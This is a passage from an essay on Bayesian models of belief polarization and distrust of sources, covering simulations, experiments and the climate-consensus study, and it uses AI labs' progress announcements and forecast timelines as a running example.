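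It is less clear what the messages in this simulation represent. If they are statements of opinion, repetition alone is convincing, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model. Olsson finds this counterintuitive, so he prefers to treat each message as a new argument. This avoids the problem but makes reversal harder to defend, because he also assumes that speakers only give arguments they think are sound. A listener who can examine an argument has less reason to believe the opposite just because of who made it. Reversal makes more sense for bare assertions, such as a score that nobody outside the lab can reproduce.

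Olsson's *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* later responded to a study by Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), which found that group polarization was very robust in the Laputa model. That finding bears on how easily the model produces extreme views, but not on how often real people consider each other less reliable than chance.

### When disagreement itself causes distrust

Olsson had to choose how much people distrusted each other at the start. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) made distrust depend on disagreement, so people discount evidence more the further its source's beliefs are from their own. Their main example is the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on one side think their opponents are quacks, while those on the other think their opponents have bent to industry interests.

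In the simulations, scientists choose between two treatments. They know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist assigns a probability to B being better. Those who put it above 0.5 test B and share their results with everyone, while the rest use A, which provides no new evidence.

A scientist who hears about a result E may doubt that it really occurred. If x is her probability that it did, her new belief in the hypothesis H that B is better is

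P(H | E) × x + P(H | not E) × (1 − x).

This is Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall set

x = 1 − dk(1 − P(E)),

where d is the distance between the two scientists' beliefs, k is how quickly distrust grows with distance, and P(E) is how probable she thought the result was beforehand. If x would be negative, they set it to zero. When dk is 1, x equals P(E), so the report tells her nothing. With k = 2, this happens when their beliefs are 0.5 apart. Beyond that distance, she thinks the result less likely to have occurred because he reported it, and she updates against it. In a second version of the model, dk can't go above 1, so scientists ignore distant colleagues but never reverse.

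Discounting a source's evidence can widen a disagreement even when it doesn't reverse the update. In one of O'Connor and Weatherall's examples, a scientist whose belief is 0.6 tests B ten times and sees seven successes. Her belief rises to 0.88. A colleague at 0.3 hears the result and rises to 0.45, but he would have risen to 0.68 if he had fully trusted her. Both have moved toward the truth, but they are now 0.43 apart instead of 0.30, so he will discount her next result more heavily.

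O'Connor and Weatherall ran these models 1,000 times for each of many combinations of settings, with groups of 2 to 20 scientists. Without distrust, every group reached a consensus, usually the right one. When scientists ignored colleagues whose beliefs were far from their own, 40% of runs ended in a true consensus, 10% in a false one, and 50% in a lasting split. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the settings included. When scientists instead reversed their updates on those colleagues' evidence, splits were slightly more common, and more scientists generally ended up with the false belief. The doubters' confidence in the true belief also fell below 0.01, rather than staying at various low levels.

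The reversal requires strange beliefs about colleagues, though. Suppose the scientist who saw seven successes now has a belief of 0.9 in B and reports them to someone whose belief is 0.1. With k = 2, the formula gives x = 0, so the listener is sure the result did not occur. Bayes' rule gives this only if she thinks her colleague would never report seven successes after seeing them. Their disagreement about a treatment is hardly a reason to think so. Her belief in B also falls only from 0.10 to 0.08, because learning that an experiment did not produce exactly seven successes is only weak evidence about the treatment. It takes many such reports to drive the doubters' beliefs down.

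O'Connor and Weatherall claim that people use rules similar to theirs and can often justify doing so, but not that their rule is rational. They note that everyone in their simulations reports real data, so distrust can only do harm there. They contrast this with the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which American tobacco firms set up in 1954 and used to spread selected, misleading results about smoking. People who learned to ignore the committee were better off.

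Smokers were probably right to ignore most of what the tobacco firms' committee published, since it would have defended cigarettes whether or not they were harmful. But a smoker might reasonably have taken the committee's founding as a bad sign, because the firms would have had less need for a committee to reassure people if cigarettes had been harmless.

### Separating honesty from competence

The two sides in the Lyme dispute distrust each other for different reasons. One side considers its opponents incompetent quacks, and the other considers its opponents dishonest researchers who bend to industry. Psychologists who study persuasion make the same distinction between expertise and trustworthiness. Olsson's m combines the two in one number, so it doesn't show how differently they affect an update.

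Suppose a source is competent with probability c, in which case it knows whether the claim is true. An incompetent source can only guess, and is equally likely to come down on either side. Separately, the source is honest with probability o, and an honest source says what it thinks. If a dishonest source always says the opposite of what it thinks, then

P(yes | claim true) = co + (1 − c)/2

P(yes | claim false) = c(1 − o) + (1 − c)/2.

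The likelihood ratio is below 1 exactly when o, the listener's probability that the source is honest, is below 0.5, provided that the source's competence, c, is above zero. Greater competence makes the update larger without changing its direction. If the listener thinks the source is probably honest, with o = 0.8, raising c from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the ratio from 1.27 to 3.35. If they think it is probably dishonest, with o = 0.3, the same change lowers the ratio from 0.85 to 0.47, because a more competent liar is less likely to tell the truth by accident.

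Now suppose that a dishonest source is merely a promoter and says yes whatever it knows. With o = 0.3 and c = 0.9, an honest source says yes to a true claim with probability 0.95 and to a false one with probability 0.05. Multiplying these by 0.3 and adding the 0.7 chance of a promoter gives 0.985 for a true claim and 0.715 for a false one. The ratio is 1.38, so a yes raises belief in the claim.

In the running example, suppose a lab announces that AI is on the fast path. The reader has a prior of 0.20 for the fast path and thinks the lab is honest with probability 0.3. Their median starts at 24.0 years.

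| What a dishonest lab does | Competence | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the fast path | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverts | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 29.2 years |
| Inverts | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 25.4 years |
| Promotes | 0.9 | 1.38 | 0.26 | 21.0 years |
| Promotes | 0.2 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 23.4 years |

In all four rows, the reader thinks the lab is probably dishonest. Whether the forecast gets longer or shorter depends only on what the reader thinks dishonest labs do. If the reader thinks such labs say the opposite of what they believe, trying to win the reader over by praising the lab's researchers will lengthen the forecast further.

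Most readers probably don't think all dishonest labs behave the same way. Suppose the reader thinks the lab is honest with probability o, an inverter with probability v, and otherwise a promoter. Promoters and guessers are equally likely to say yes to a true claim and a false one, so they affect the size of the update but not its direction. The probability of a yes is c(o − v) higher for a true claim than for a false one. The reader should therefore reverse the update exactly when they think the lab is more likely to be an inverter than honest.

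This means the more distrustful of two readers may believe the announcement more. Suppose both think the lab is competent with probability 0.9. The first gives the lab a 0.10 chance of being honest and a 0.90 chance of being a promoter. This reader's likelihood ratio is 1.10, so their belief in the fast path rises from 0.20 to 0.22. The second gives the lab a 0.45 chance of being honest and a 0.55 chance of being an inverter. This reader trusts the lab far more, but their likelihood ratio is 0.83, so their belief falls from 0.20 to 0.17.

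Someone who thinks labs will announce anything to raise money regards the announcements as promotion, and should give them little or no weight. To reverse the update, they would need to believe more specifically that this lab's claims tend to be false *because* it makes them when it has nothing better to show, or for some similar reason.

### Whether a source would keep inverting

One objection is that a source that always inverts the truth doesn't deceive anyone who knows that it does. If a lab says progress is fast exactly when it is slow, a reader who knows this learns as much from it as from an honest lab. "Fast" and "slow" have swapped meanings, as words did for Olsson's liars who distrusted each other. A source that wanted to mislead this reader would therefore stop inverting.

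Economists study such situations as cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker can make without effort or penalty and that the listener can't verify. Suppose a source knows whether a claim is true, is honest with probability 0.3, and otherwise wants the listener to be wrong. If a dishonest source always lied, the source's statements would be right only 30% of the time, so the listener should believe the opposite of what it says. A dishonest source could then mislead the listener by telling the truth. But if it always did so, the listener would believe its statements, and it would do better to lie.

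If the source is honest with probability 0.3, the two sides reach an equilibrium only when a dishonest source lies about 71% of the time. The source's statements are then right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29, or about 0.5, so the listener ignores them. If the source is honest with probability 0.6, a dishonest source can lie every time, because the listener will still believe its claims more than before. In both cases, the listener never treats the source's statement as evidence against the claim. This is a better argument for the anonymous commenter's view that a deceiver's word should never count against a claim, because if it did, the deceiver would change what it said.

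Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) extends this reasoning to repeated encounters. The listener doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy, and an enemy may tell the truth at first to earn the credibility it needs to deceive the listener later, when more is at stake. So a good record on small claims is weaker evidence of honesty on large ones than it seems.

One reply is that the argument assumes the source and the listener understand each other's intentions well enough to adjust, which they often don't. A reader who meets a lab's claims for the first time can coherently believe that the lab inverts, even if the lab would behave differently if it knew what the reader was thinking. The participants in Collins and colleagues' experiments were in this position, since the drug addict and the oven salesperson were characters in written scenarios and couldn't change their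 behaviour in response. The argument also doesn't apply to unintended inversion, such as that of a gauge with crossed wires, which will keep giving wrong readings even after people notice.

A lab also speaks to many audiences at once. Suppose 30% of its listeners reverse what it says and 70% believe it. If the lab wants as many people as possible to be wrong, it should keep lying, even though every lie leaves the 30% better informed. The skeptics are then right to reverse its claims, and they stay right because switching to the truth would mislead fewer people. The lab could have reason to keep lying even if most listeners were skeptics, as long as the people who believe it control most of the money.

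But few labs want people to be wrong for its own sake. A lab that wants investors to think progress is fast wants this whether progress is fast or slow. If investors trust the lab, it has a reason to announce good news in both cases, which is promotion. A mixed audience gives the lab a reason to invert only if announcing good news is worth more to it when progress is slow.

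## Networks in which the same data move two people in opposite directions

A reader who thinks a lab is honest will move towards its claims, while one who thinks it inverts the truth will move away from them. Jern and colleagues let people differ only in their priors for the root nodes (those without parents), so two readers have to agree about what trustworthy and untrustworthy labs announce. The readers can still disagree about whether this lab is trustworthy and how likely the fast path was before the announcement.

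Under these rules one announcement can still move them in opposite directions, but only in some networks and only with some tables.

### Two families of networks

Jern and colleagues start with a two-node network, in which an arrow runs from a hypothesis H to data D, and look at what changes when they add a third variable V. They leave out networks with an unconnected node and networks in which another variable depends on D. The seven remaining three-node networks and the original two-node network fall into two families.

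In Family 1, two people with the same tables always move in the same direction. The two-node network belongs here, as do four larger ones in which V is a second piece of evidence about H, a cause of H, or a step between H and D. Family 2 contains the other three networks, in which people can move in opposite directions:

- H and V are separate causes of D, like the strength of the chess players and the colour of Smith's pieces.
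- V causes both H and D, with no arrow between H and D.
- V causes both H and D, and H also causes D.

Each of these three networks has a path from a root node to the data that doesn't pass through the hypothesis. People can disagree about that root node, and therefore about what the data mean.

The proof adds one more node, β, which stands for the person doing the reasoning and has an arrow to every root node. Setting β to A gives the root nodes Alice's priors, and setting it to B gives them Bob's. A single network now holds both people's beliefs, and Alice's likelihood ratio is

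P(D | H = 1, β = A) / P(D | H = 0, β = A).

In Family 1, every path from β to D passes through H. Once H is known, learning who is reasoning adds nothing about D, so β drops out of the formula. Alice and Bob then have the same ratio, so it can't be above 1 for one and below 1 for the other. In Family 2, β stays in the formula, so the two ratios can differ.

Contrary updating requires a path that avoids H, but such a path is not always enough. Jern, Chang and Kemp discuss an exception in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), an earlier paper on the same networks. Contrary updating is impossible if V has only two values, causes both H and D, and is the only link between them. V and D form a two-node network of their own, so the data move everyone's belief about V in the same direction. Everyone also shares the table linking V to H, so their beliefs about H move in the same direction too.

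Family 1 includes the earlier example of a lab that was reliable with probability 0.9 on the fast path and 0.3 on the slow path, and whose announcement had a likelihood ratio of 0.71. The path is the only root node in that network, so everyone who accepts its probability tables gets the same ratio and should lengthen their forecast. The example explains how a reader can reverse an update, but not why another reader would disagree.

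These results also assume that there are only two hypotheses. With more, people who agree completely about the lab can move in opposite directions on one of them. Danenberg shows that two people's beliefs must move in the same direction on the state that makes the signal most probable, and likewise on the state that makes it least probable, but may move in opposite directions on all the others. Suppose there is a medium path between the fast and slow ones, and an announcement has probability 0.8 on the fast path, 0.4 on the medium path and 0.1 on the slow path. (These numbers are invented, like all others below that don't come from a named work.) A reader who starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three paths raises the medium path from 0.30 to 0.46. A reader who starts with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 lowers it from 0.30 to 0.20. Both have moved towards the fast path. A survey that asked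 only about the medium path, for example AGI in the 2030s, could therefore record opposite updates from two people who both now expect AGI sooner.

### How much distrust reverses one announcement

In the simplest Family 2 network for an announcement, the path and the lab's trustworthiness are separate causes of the announcement. A reader can find the direction of the update by subtracting the announcement's two probabilities instead of dividing them.

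Let r be the reader's probability that the lab is trustworthy. Let g be how much more probable a trustworthy lab's announcement is on the fast path than on the slow path, and let w be how much more probable an untrustworthy lab's announcement is on the *slow* path than on the fast path. Averaged over the two kinds of lab, the announcement is more probable on the fast path by

rg − (1 − r)w.

If g is positive, the reader should reverse the update exactly when

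r < w / (g + w).

The prior for the fast path doesn't appear in this condition. The threshold is above zero only if w is positive, which means that in the table an untrustworthy lab's announcement is likelier when the hypothesis is false. Without an inverting pair of rows, both differences the reader averages would favour the fast path or be neutral, so no amount of distrust could make the average negative. Randomising and promoting sources both have w = 0.

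The example used earlier with Noor and Yang's formula had a trustworthy lab announcing a record with probability 0.8 on the fast path and 0.2 on the slow path, and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.3 and 0.9. Here g and w are both 0.6, so the threshold is 0.5. Take two readers who accept this table:

| | Trust in the lab | Fast path before | Likelihood ratio | Fast path after | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
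| Trusting reader | 0.8 | 0.50 | 2.06 | 0.67 | 10.9 to 7.5 years |
| Distrustful reader | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 24.0 to 28.6 years |

So two people can agree about how both kinds of lab behave and follow Bayes' rule, yet the same announcement can move their forecasts further apart.

The threshold is much lower if untrustworthy labs are only slightly more likely to announce a record on the slow path than on the fast path. Suppose a trustworthy lab announces a record with probability 0.9 on the fast path and 0.1 on the slow path, while an untrustworthy lab does so with probability 0.8 on the fast path and 0.9 on the slow path. The threshold is then 0.11. I think most skeptics' view of labs is closer to this example than to the previous table. If so, they would have to be almost sure that a lab was untrustworthy before its announcement should lengthen their forecast.

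Whether contrary updating widens a gap depends on how trust is paired with prior beliefs. If the two readers in the table kept their levels of trust but traded priors on the fast path, both would end up at about 0.34. Any network that allows divergence also allows convergence, and vice versa, though psychologists have often treated convergence after mixed evidence as rational and divergence as irrational. Jern and colleagues prove the equivalence for two-valued data by swapping the labels on the two outcomes, which turns any probability table that produces divergence into one that produces convergence from the same priors.

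Their 2009 paper has an example with an inverting source. Alice and Bob are deciding whether to promote Carol, whose résumé mentions that she appears in *The Directory of Notable People*. If the directory is reputable, a qualified candidate mentions it with probability 0.9 and an unqualified one with probability 0.1. If it is disreputable, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, because weak candidates are more likely to pad a résumé with it. The mention therefore counts in Carol's favor only for a reader who thinks the chance that the directory is reputable is above one third. Alice puts that chance at 0.9, and her belief that Carol is qualified rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Bob puts it at 0.01, and his belief falls from 0.40 to 0.13. (The printed table swaps their opinions of the directory, which contradicts the text and would make them converge.) The inversion comes from which candidates choose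 to mention the directory, so it can happen even if every entry is accurate.

### Why mixed studies can strengthen both sides

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. After reading both, supporters believed in deterrence more strongly and opponents believed in it less. Jern and colleagues show that this result, which many psychologists have cited as plain irrationality, could follow from Bayes' rule if participants thought that researchers tend to find what they expect to find. In their network, deterrence and expert opinion are separate causes of a study's result.

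| Death penalty deters crime | Most experts think it does | Probability that a study finds deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

Alice gives a probability of 0.8 to deterrence and 0.2 to most experts believing in it. Bob gives 0.2 and 0.8, so both expect most experts to disagree with them.

The probability that one study finds deterrence and the next doesn't is 0.25 if the experts are wrong, because each result is then a coin toss, and 0.09 if they are right. Alice gives this pair of results a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218 if the death penalty deters crime, and 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122 if it doesn't. Her likelihood ratio is 1.79, so her belief in deterrence rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Bob's two probabilities are swapped, so his belief falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

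For both people, the conflict between the studies raises the probability that the experts are wrong from 0.68 to 0.86. Because they disagree about what the experts think, they draw opposite conclusions about deterrence. If they saw a reliable survey of expert opinion, only their priors for deterrence would still differ, and the two studies would move them in the same direction.

A single study can't move Alice and Bob in opposite directions, because it is more likely to find deterrence if deterrence exists, whatever the experts think. One favourable study raises Alice's probability of deterrence to 0.93 and Bob's to 0.33, while one unfavourable study lowers them to 0.67 and 0.07. The inverting rows appear only when the two studies are treated as one piece of data. If the experts believe in deterrence, the studies are more likely to conflict when the experts are wrong, which means that deterrence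 doesn't exist.

The model also predicts that favourable studies will move supporters more and unfavourable ones will move opponents more, as Lord and colleagues found. It fits less well for people who read the favourable study first. Supporters in that group became slightly more confident after the unfavourable study, although the model predicts that they would become less confident. Lord and colleagues reported no measure of variance, so it is hard to know whether this was noise.

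Jern and colleagues give a second explanation that doesn't involve expert opinion. Suppose the effect of the death penalty has four possible strengths, and people count the top two as deterrence. A study finds the true strength with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Alice thinks a very strong effect is much likelier than a very weak one, so when one study finds a very strong effect and another finds a very weak one, she treats the very weak result as a fluke. Her belief in deterrence rises from 0.80 to 0.85. Bob thinks the reverse, and his belief falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Nobody knows whether the participants had either set of beliefs, and Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule them out.

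Lord and colleagues didn't object when people found a study less credible because it contradicted their beliefs, but they did object when people then used the evidence filtered in this way to strengthen those beliefs. Alice takes this second step in both models, and Bayes' rule requires it. She would be making a mistake only if she left no probability that the unwelcome study was right.

A stricter limit on such models is that nobody who follows Bayes' rule can predict which way their belief will move. *Rational Polarization*, by Kevin Dorst, points out that this follows because a prior has to equal the average of the possible posteriors. Before Alice knows anything about the two studies, her expected belief after reading them is still 0.80, because the chance that they both find no deterrence balances the other outcomes. If she learns in advance that they conflict, her belief should rise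 to 0.88 immediately, and reading them should not change it further. Similarly, a skeptic who can predict that next month's announcements will make them more skeptical should be more skeptical now.

### One story and two world views

Batson (1975) found that participants' beliefs diverged after a single piece of evidence. They read a story in which church leaders covered up new evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. The more religious participants became more certain of their faith, and the less religious ones became less certain.

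Jern and colleagues model this with the third network in Family 2, where a world view affects both the hypothesis and the data. Someone with a Christian world view assigns a probability of 0.9 to Jesus being divine, and someone with a secular one assigns 0.1. Both then learn that Christians often have their faith challenged. If Jesus is not divine, both give this a probability of 0.4. If he is divine, the person with the Christian view gives it 0.6, expecting believers to face persecution, but the person with the secular view gives it only 0.01, expecting a real god to protect them.

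Alice gives the Christian world view a probability of 0.9, so her prior that Jesus was divine is 0.82. Her likelihood ratio for the data is 1.48, which raises that probability to 0.87. Bob gives the world view a probability of 0.1, so his prior is 0.18. His likelihood ratio is 0.76, which lowers it to 0.14. Bob's probability falls because the data are assigned a probability of only 0.01 if Jesus was divine but the Christian world view is false. If that figure were 0.4, the same as if Jesus was not divine, Bob's ratio would be 1.25 and his belief in Jesus's divinity would rise slightly.

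This account is less convincing than the ones for the death penalty. It treats the story only as evidence that people challenge Christianity and leaves out what the story claims to reveal. A believer who thought the cover-up might be real should also count that claim as evidence against their faith. The same distinction matters for a lab's announcement, which is evidence that the lab wants attention and, possibly, that its model did well.

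### How often random networks diverge

Jern and colleagues tested whether their examples were unusual by generating random probability tables for the three Family 2 networks, with 20,000 trials in each simulation. In every trial, two simulated people shared the tables but had different random priors. The researchers drew probabilities uniformly in one set of simulations and favoured values near 0 and 1 in another. For the network in which V is the only link between H and D, they gave V four values, since two would have made divergence impossible.

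| Network | Divergence, probabilities near 0 and 1 | Divergence, uniform probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| H and V separately cause D | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| V causes H and D | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| V causes H and D, and H causes D | 6.4% | 8.0% |

The 2009 paper gives figures about twice as high, because it also counts convergence.

These percentages show that divergence doesn't need finely tuned numbers, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. In the network where H and V are separate causes, contrary updating requires the data to favour H under one value of V and count against it under the other. Random tables have this property half the time. If V is a lab's trustworthiness, the simulation in effect assumes that an untrustworthy lab is as likely to invert as not. Someone who thinks most untrustworthy labs promote should expect divergence far less often.

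### The diagnosis experiment

Existing experiments couldn't show whether people diverge for good reasons, because nobody knew what the participants assumed. Jern and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they supplied the assumptions. They recruited 417 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them a chart of how many past patients had each of four diseases. Two of the diseases were "allozedic" and two were "hypozedic", both invented words. Participants said which class they thought a new patient's disease belonged to and how sure they were, then answered again after seeing two contradictory test results.

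The test results differed between three conditions. In the polarization condition, one test pointed to the most common disease in the favoured class and the other to a very rare disease in the opposite class. The second result was probably an error, so participants should have become more certain of the favoured class. In the moderation condition, one test pointed to the more common disease in the opposite class and the other to the less common disease in the favoured class, so participants should have become less certain of the favoured class. In the control condition, the tests indicated only the class and cancelled each other out.

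Jern and colleagues illustrate the design with a doctor who gives the two allozedic diseases probabilities of 0.05 and 0.30 and the two hypozedic ones 0.25 and 0.40, for a hypozedic total of 0.65. With the same likelihoods as in the four-strength model, 0.7 and 0.1, the polarization results raise that total to 0.82 and the moderation results lower it to 0.50. The charts in the experiment were even more lopsided.

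Some participants also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, after reading that both could not be.

| Condition | Correct response | Commonest response with the forced choice | Commonest response without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | More certain | More certain (43%) | Less certain (40%) |
| Moderation | Less certain | Less certain (63%) | Less certain (52%) |
| Control | No change | No change and less certain (39% each) | No change (42%) |

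People did respond to the priors. Compared with the control condition, significantly more of them became more certain in the polarization condition and less certain in the moderation condition, with or without the forced choice. But without the forced choice, the most common response in the polarization condition was to become less certain, the opposite of what the model required. With the forced choice, the correct answer led, but not by a statistically significant margin. Many participants seem to have treated any conflict between tests as a reason for doubt, whatever the chart showed.

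The experiment supports the claim that people are more likely to polarize when they should, but it doesn't show that most people polarize in those cases. It also didn't involve distrust or a single report that participants could treat as evidence against what it claimed. Jern and colleagues deliberately chose a subject that nobody had feelings about.

### Disagreement about sources alone

The death-penalty model works only if participants have particular beliefs about experts. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (2021), Henderson and Gebharter look for a more general explanation based on people's opinions of their sources, which they nearly always have. They use Bovens and Hartmann's model, where a is again the probability that an unreliable source says yes. A person's initial trust in a source is independent of their belief in the hypothesis, so they can't start out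 distrusting a source because they dislike its conclusion.

As before, one report can't make two people diverge about the claim, though it can make them diverge about the source. Two conflicting reports from independent sources can do both. If the first source says yes and the second says no, and a person's trust in them is r₁ and r₂, belief in the claim falls when

a × r₂/(1 − r₂) > (1 − a) × r₁/(1 − r₁).

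When a is 0.5, people move towards the source they trust more. When a is higher, a yes is weaker evidence and a no is stronger. At a = 0.9, someone whose trust in the first source is 0.6 will still side with the second source if their trust in it is above 0.14.

In Henderson and Gebharter's example, a is 0.4. Alice has a prior of 0.75 and trusts the first source at 0.6 and the second at 0.4. Bob has a prior of 0.25 and trusts the first source at 0.4 and the second at 0.6. Alice's credence rises to 0.87 and Bob's falls to 0.20. If they had both started at 0.50, they would have ended at 0.69 and 0.43. In *Polarization and Disagreement*, Henderson (2026) highlights cases like this, in which differences in trust are enough to separate people who began with the same opinion.

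None of these results requires an inverting source. Bob's belief falls because he finds the no more persuasive than the yes, and the yes alone would have raised it. Henderson and Gebharter do use inverting rows in two introductory examples, before they set out their own model. In one, adapted from Jern and colleagues, a medical test works backwards for patients with low blood sugar. For them, it is positive with probability 0.1 if they have the disease and 0.8 if they don't. One positive result raises Alice's belief that the patient has the disease from 0.80 to 0.88 and lowers Bob's from 0.20 to 0.08, because Alice thinks the patient's blood sugar is probably high and Bob thinks it is probably low.

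Henderson and Gebharter admit that their model probably doesn't explain the death-penalty experiment. Participants read about both studies on similar cards and had no reason to trust one more than the other beforehand. When people trust both sources equally, the direction of the update depends only on a, so two people who agree on a can't diverge. The model suits situations where people already have favourite sources, such as newspapers, the police or AI labs.

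It also gives no reason to expect divergence most of the time. If every combination of trust levels is equally likely, two people move in opposite directions on the hypothesis in at most half of cases, and diverge in at most a quarter. Adding equal numbers of reports on each side doesn't raise this maximum. But *Change My View?* (2026) describes models by Freeborn of larger networks, in which people share a network of many beliefs, including beliefs about sources, and differ only in their priors. In these models, more shared evidence can entrench disagreement on some questions even while people's beliefs as a whole become more alike.

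In AI forecasting, the effect of mixed evidence can easily be mistaken for reversal. Suppose a lab says that AI is on the fast path and an independent evaluator says that it isn't. A reader whose prior for the fast path is 0.20 trusts the lab at 0.3 and the evaluator at 0.6, and a is 0.5 for both. The lab's claim alone raises the reader's belief to 0.32 and shortens their median timeline from 24.0 to 17.8 years. The evaluator's report then lowers their belief to 0.10 and lengthens the median to 29.3 years. Someone who asked for the reader's forecast only before the announcement and a week after it would see a longer timeline and might conclude that the lab's claim had backfired.

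## The climate-consensus model of Cook and Lewandowsky

Jern and colleagues chose the numbers in their networks by hand, to show what was possible. In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky estimated theirs from people's answers in an experiment. They told Americans and Australians that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In the US, the strongest supporters of free markets seemed to believe less in human-caused warming as a result.

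Cook and Lewandowsky think these people expected scientists to collude to create an appearance of agreement. The tables in their paper don't support this explanation. Someone who expects collusion but has no other unusual belief about scientists should still believe in warming slightly more after hearing about the consensus.

### The network and the experiment

The network has four nodes, each with two values. W is the person's worldview, meaning whether they strongly support free markets. T is whether climate scientists are trustworthy, H is whether humans are causing global warming, and E is whether climate scientists agree that humans are. Arrows run from W to both H and T, and from both H and T to E. Worldview can therefore affect trust in scientists, and so how a person interprets the consensus, without going through H. Contrary updating needs such a route. Since W is the only root node,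 two people who share the same conditional probability tables can differ only in their worldview.

Cook and Lewandowsky ran the experiment online in 2013 with 325 Americans and 400 Australians, whom a survey firm had selected to be roughly representative of their countries. Some participants read a short text with a graphic about the 97% agreement. In half of the conditions, participants saw a quotation from a well-qualified climate scientist, with a photograph. The quotation slightly raised belief in warming, but its effect didn't depend on worldview or country, so Cook and Lewandowsky left it out of the main analysis.

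Participants then answered questions about their views on free markets, their trust in climate scientists and the scientists' expertise. They also estimated how many climate scientists agree about warming, and how much humans had contributed to rising temperatures, rising seas and extreme weather. Participants answered these questions only once. The answers of those who didn't see the message serve as an estimate of what the others believed before reading it, so the experiment can't show that any particular person changed their mind in either direction.

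### What the message changed

The message had a large effect on perceived scientific consensus, which averaged 57% without it and 91% with it. Its effects on everything else were small, especially compared with the effect of worldview. The percentages in this table are partial eta squared, the share of variation in the answers that a factor accounts for after setting aside what the other factors explain.

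| Outcome | Effect of the message | Effect of worldview | p-value for the three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 29.8% | 7.3% | .045 |
| Belief in human-caused warming | 1.1% | 26.2% | .060 |
| Human share of climate trends | 0.9% | 13.8% | .042 |
| Trust in climate scientists | 0.7% | 13.8% | .344 |
| Perceived expertise | 0.1% | 16.5% | .010 |

The three-way interaction between message, worldview and country tests whether worldview changed the message's effect differently in the US and Australia. In Australia, the message raised belief in warming most among supporters of free markets, which narrowed the gap between them and everyone else. In the US, it widened the gap. Cook and Lewandowsky defend the small effects by pointing out that participants saw only a brief passage and a simple picture, which is fair. But the interaction for belief in warming, the outcome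 that matters most here, misses the usual 0.05 threshold, and the interactions for two other outcomes only just meet it. With five outcomes tested, one or two such results could easily be due to chance.

A significant interaction also wouldn't show that anyone's belief had fallen, because the message might have persuaded most Americans and had no effect on the strongest supporters of free markets. Cook and Lewandowsky fitted straight lines to the relation between worldview and belief, one for people who saw the message and one for people who didn't. The lines cross near the free-market end. If the real effect shrank to zero there and stayed at zero, straight lines could still cross, making it look as if the message had backfired.

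The evidence that trust fell is weaker still. Cook and Lewandowsky say the message made Americans with strong free-market views more distrustful of scientists, but the three-way interaction for trust is far from significant. They say separate analyses of each country, in a supplement, confirm their description of the results.

The paper also contradicts itself about perceived consensus. According to the abstract of *Rational Irrationality*, both perceived consensus and acceptance of warming fell among strong free-market supporters in the US. But the results section reports that the message raised Americans' perceived consensus uniformly across worldviews, and the conclusion reports the same for both countries. The abstract is probably wrong. Participants had to pass an attention check on the message to stay in the sample, so it would be surprising if a group of them came away believing there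 was less agreement. In a later paper with Ullrich Ecker, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook and Lewandowsky describe the result only as lower acceptance of climate change.

Perceived consensus did not fall, so if the experiment found a reversal, the Americans in it seem to have accepted that scientists agree and treated the agreement as a reason to doubt warming. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), which simulates scientists who update against the evidence of colleagues they distrust, connects this "anti-updating" to the backfire effect and cites Cook and Lewandowsky. But the simulated scientists doubt that the reported result occurred, whereas the Americans seem to have accepted what they were told.

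### From answers to probability tables

To fit the network, Cook and Lewandowsky rescaled every answer to run from 0 to 1 and treated it as a probability. They used the answers of people who hadn't seen the message as the network's prior beliefs, and the answers of people who had seen it as the posterior beliefs. For the second group, they set E to 1, meaning that the person was certain of the consensus. Then, separately for each country, they used a search program to look for the eight conditional probabilities that brought the network's predictions closest to the answers.

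| Probability | US | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Warming is human-caused, if W = 0 | 0.9929 | 0.9961 |
| Warming is human-caused, if W = 1 | 0.1773 | 0.0461 |
| Scientists are trustworthy, if W = 0 | 0.9845 | 0.8079 |
| Scientists are trustworthy, if W = 1 | 0.2754 | 0.4767 |
| Consensus, if H is true and scientists are trustworthy | 0.7650 | 0.9795 |
| Consensus, if H is true and scientists are untrustworthy | 0.0432 | 0.9377 |
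| Consensus, if H is false and scientists are trustworthy | 0.0112 | 0.0000 |
| Consensus, if H is false and scientists are untrustworthy | 0.8384 | 0.4812 |

The sixth and seventh rows assume that the labels in the published figure list T before H. If H came first, the two rows would swap. Listing T first fits the text better, which says that the Australian model shows no change in trust over the range of worldviews in the sample. With T first, trust at W = 0.5 stays at about 0.64 or 0.65 after the message, whereas with H first it would jump from 0.64 to 0.84. The text also says that belief in warming rose more among Australians who strongly supported free markets, which also requires T first.

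Even with the right order, the tables describe the data only roughly. At W = 0.5, the Australian table raises belief in human-caused warming from 0.52 to 0.81. That increase is implausibly large for a message that accounted for about 1% of the variation in belief. Cook and Lewandowsky say they care about the qualitative pattern rather than the accuracy of the fit, so small differences between the fitted numbers probably mean nothing.

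### Where belief in warming falls

Take an American at W = 1, the strongest possible support for free markets. Before the message, this person gives human-caused warming a probability of 0.18 and thinks scientists are trustworthy with probability 0.28. If warming is human-caused, they expect a consensus with probability

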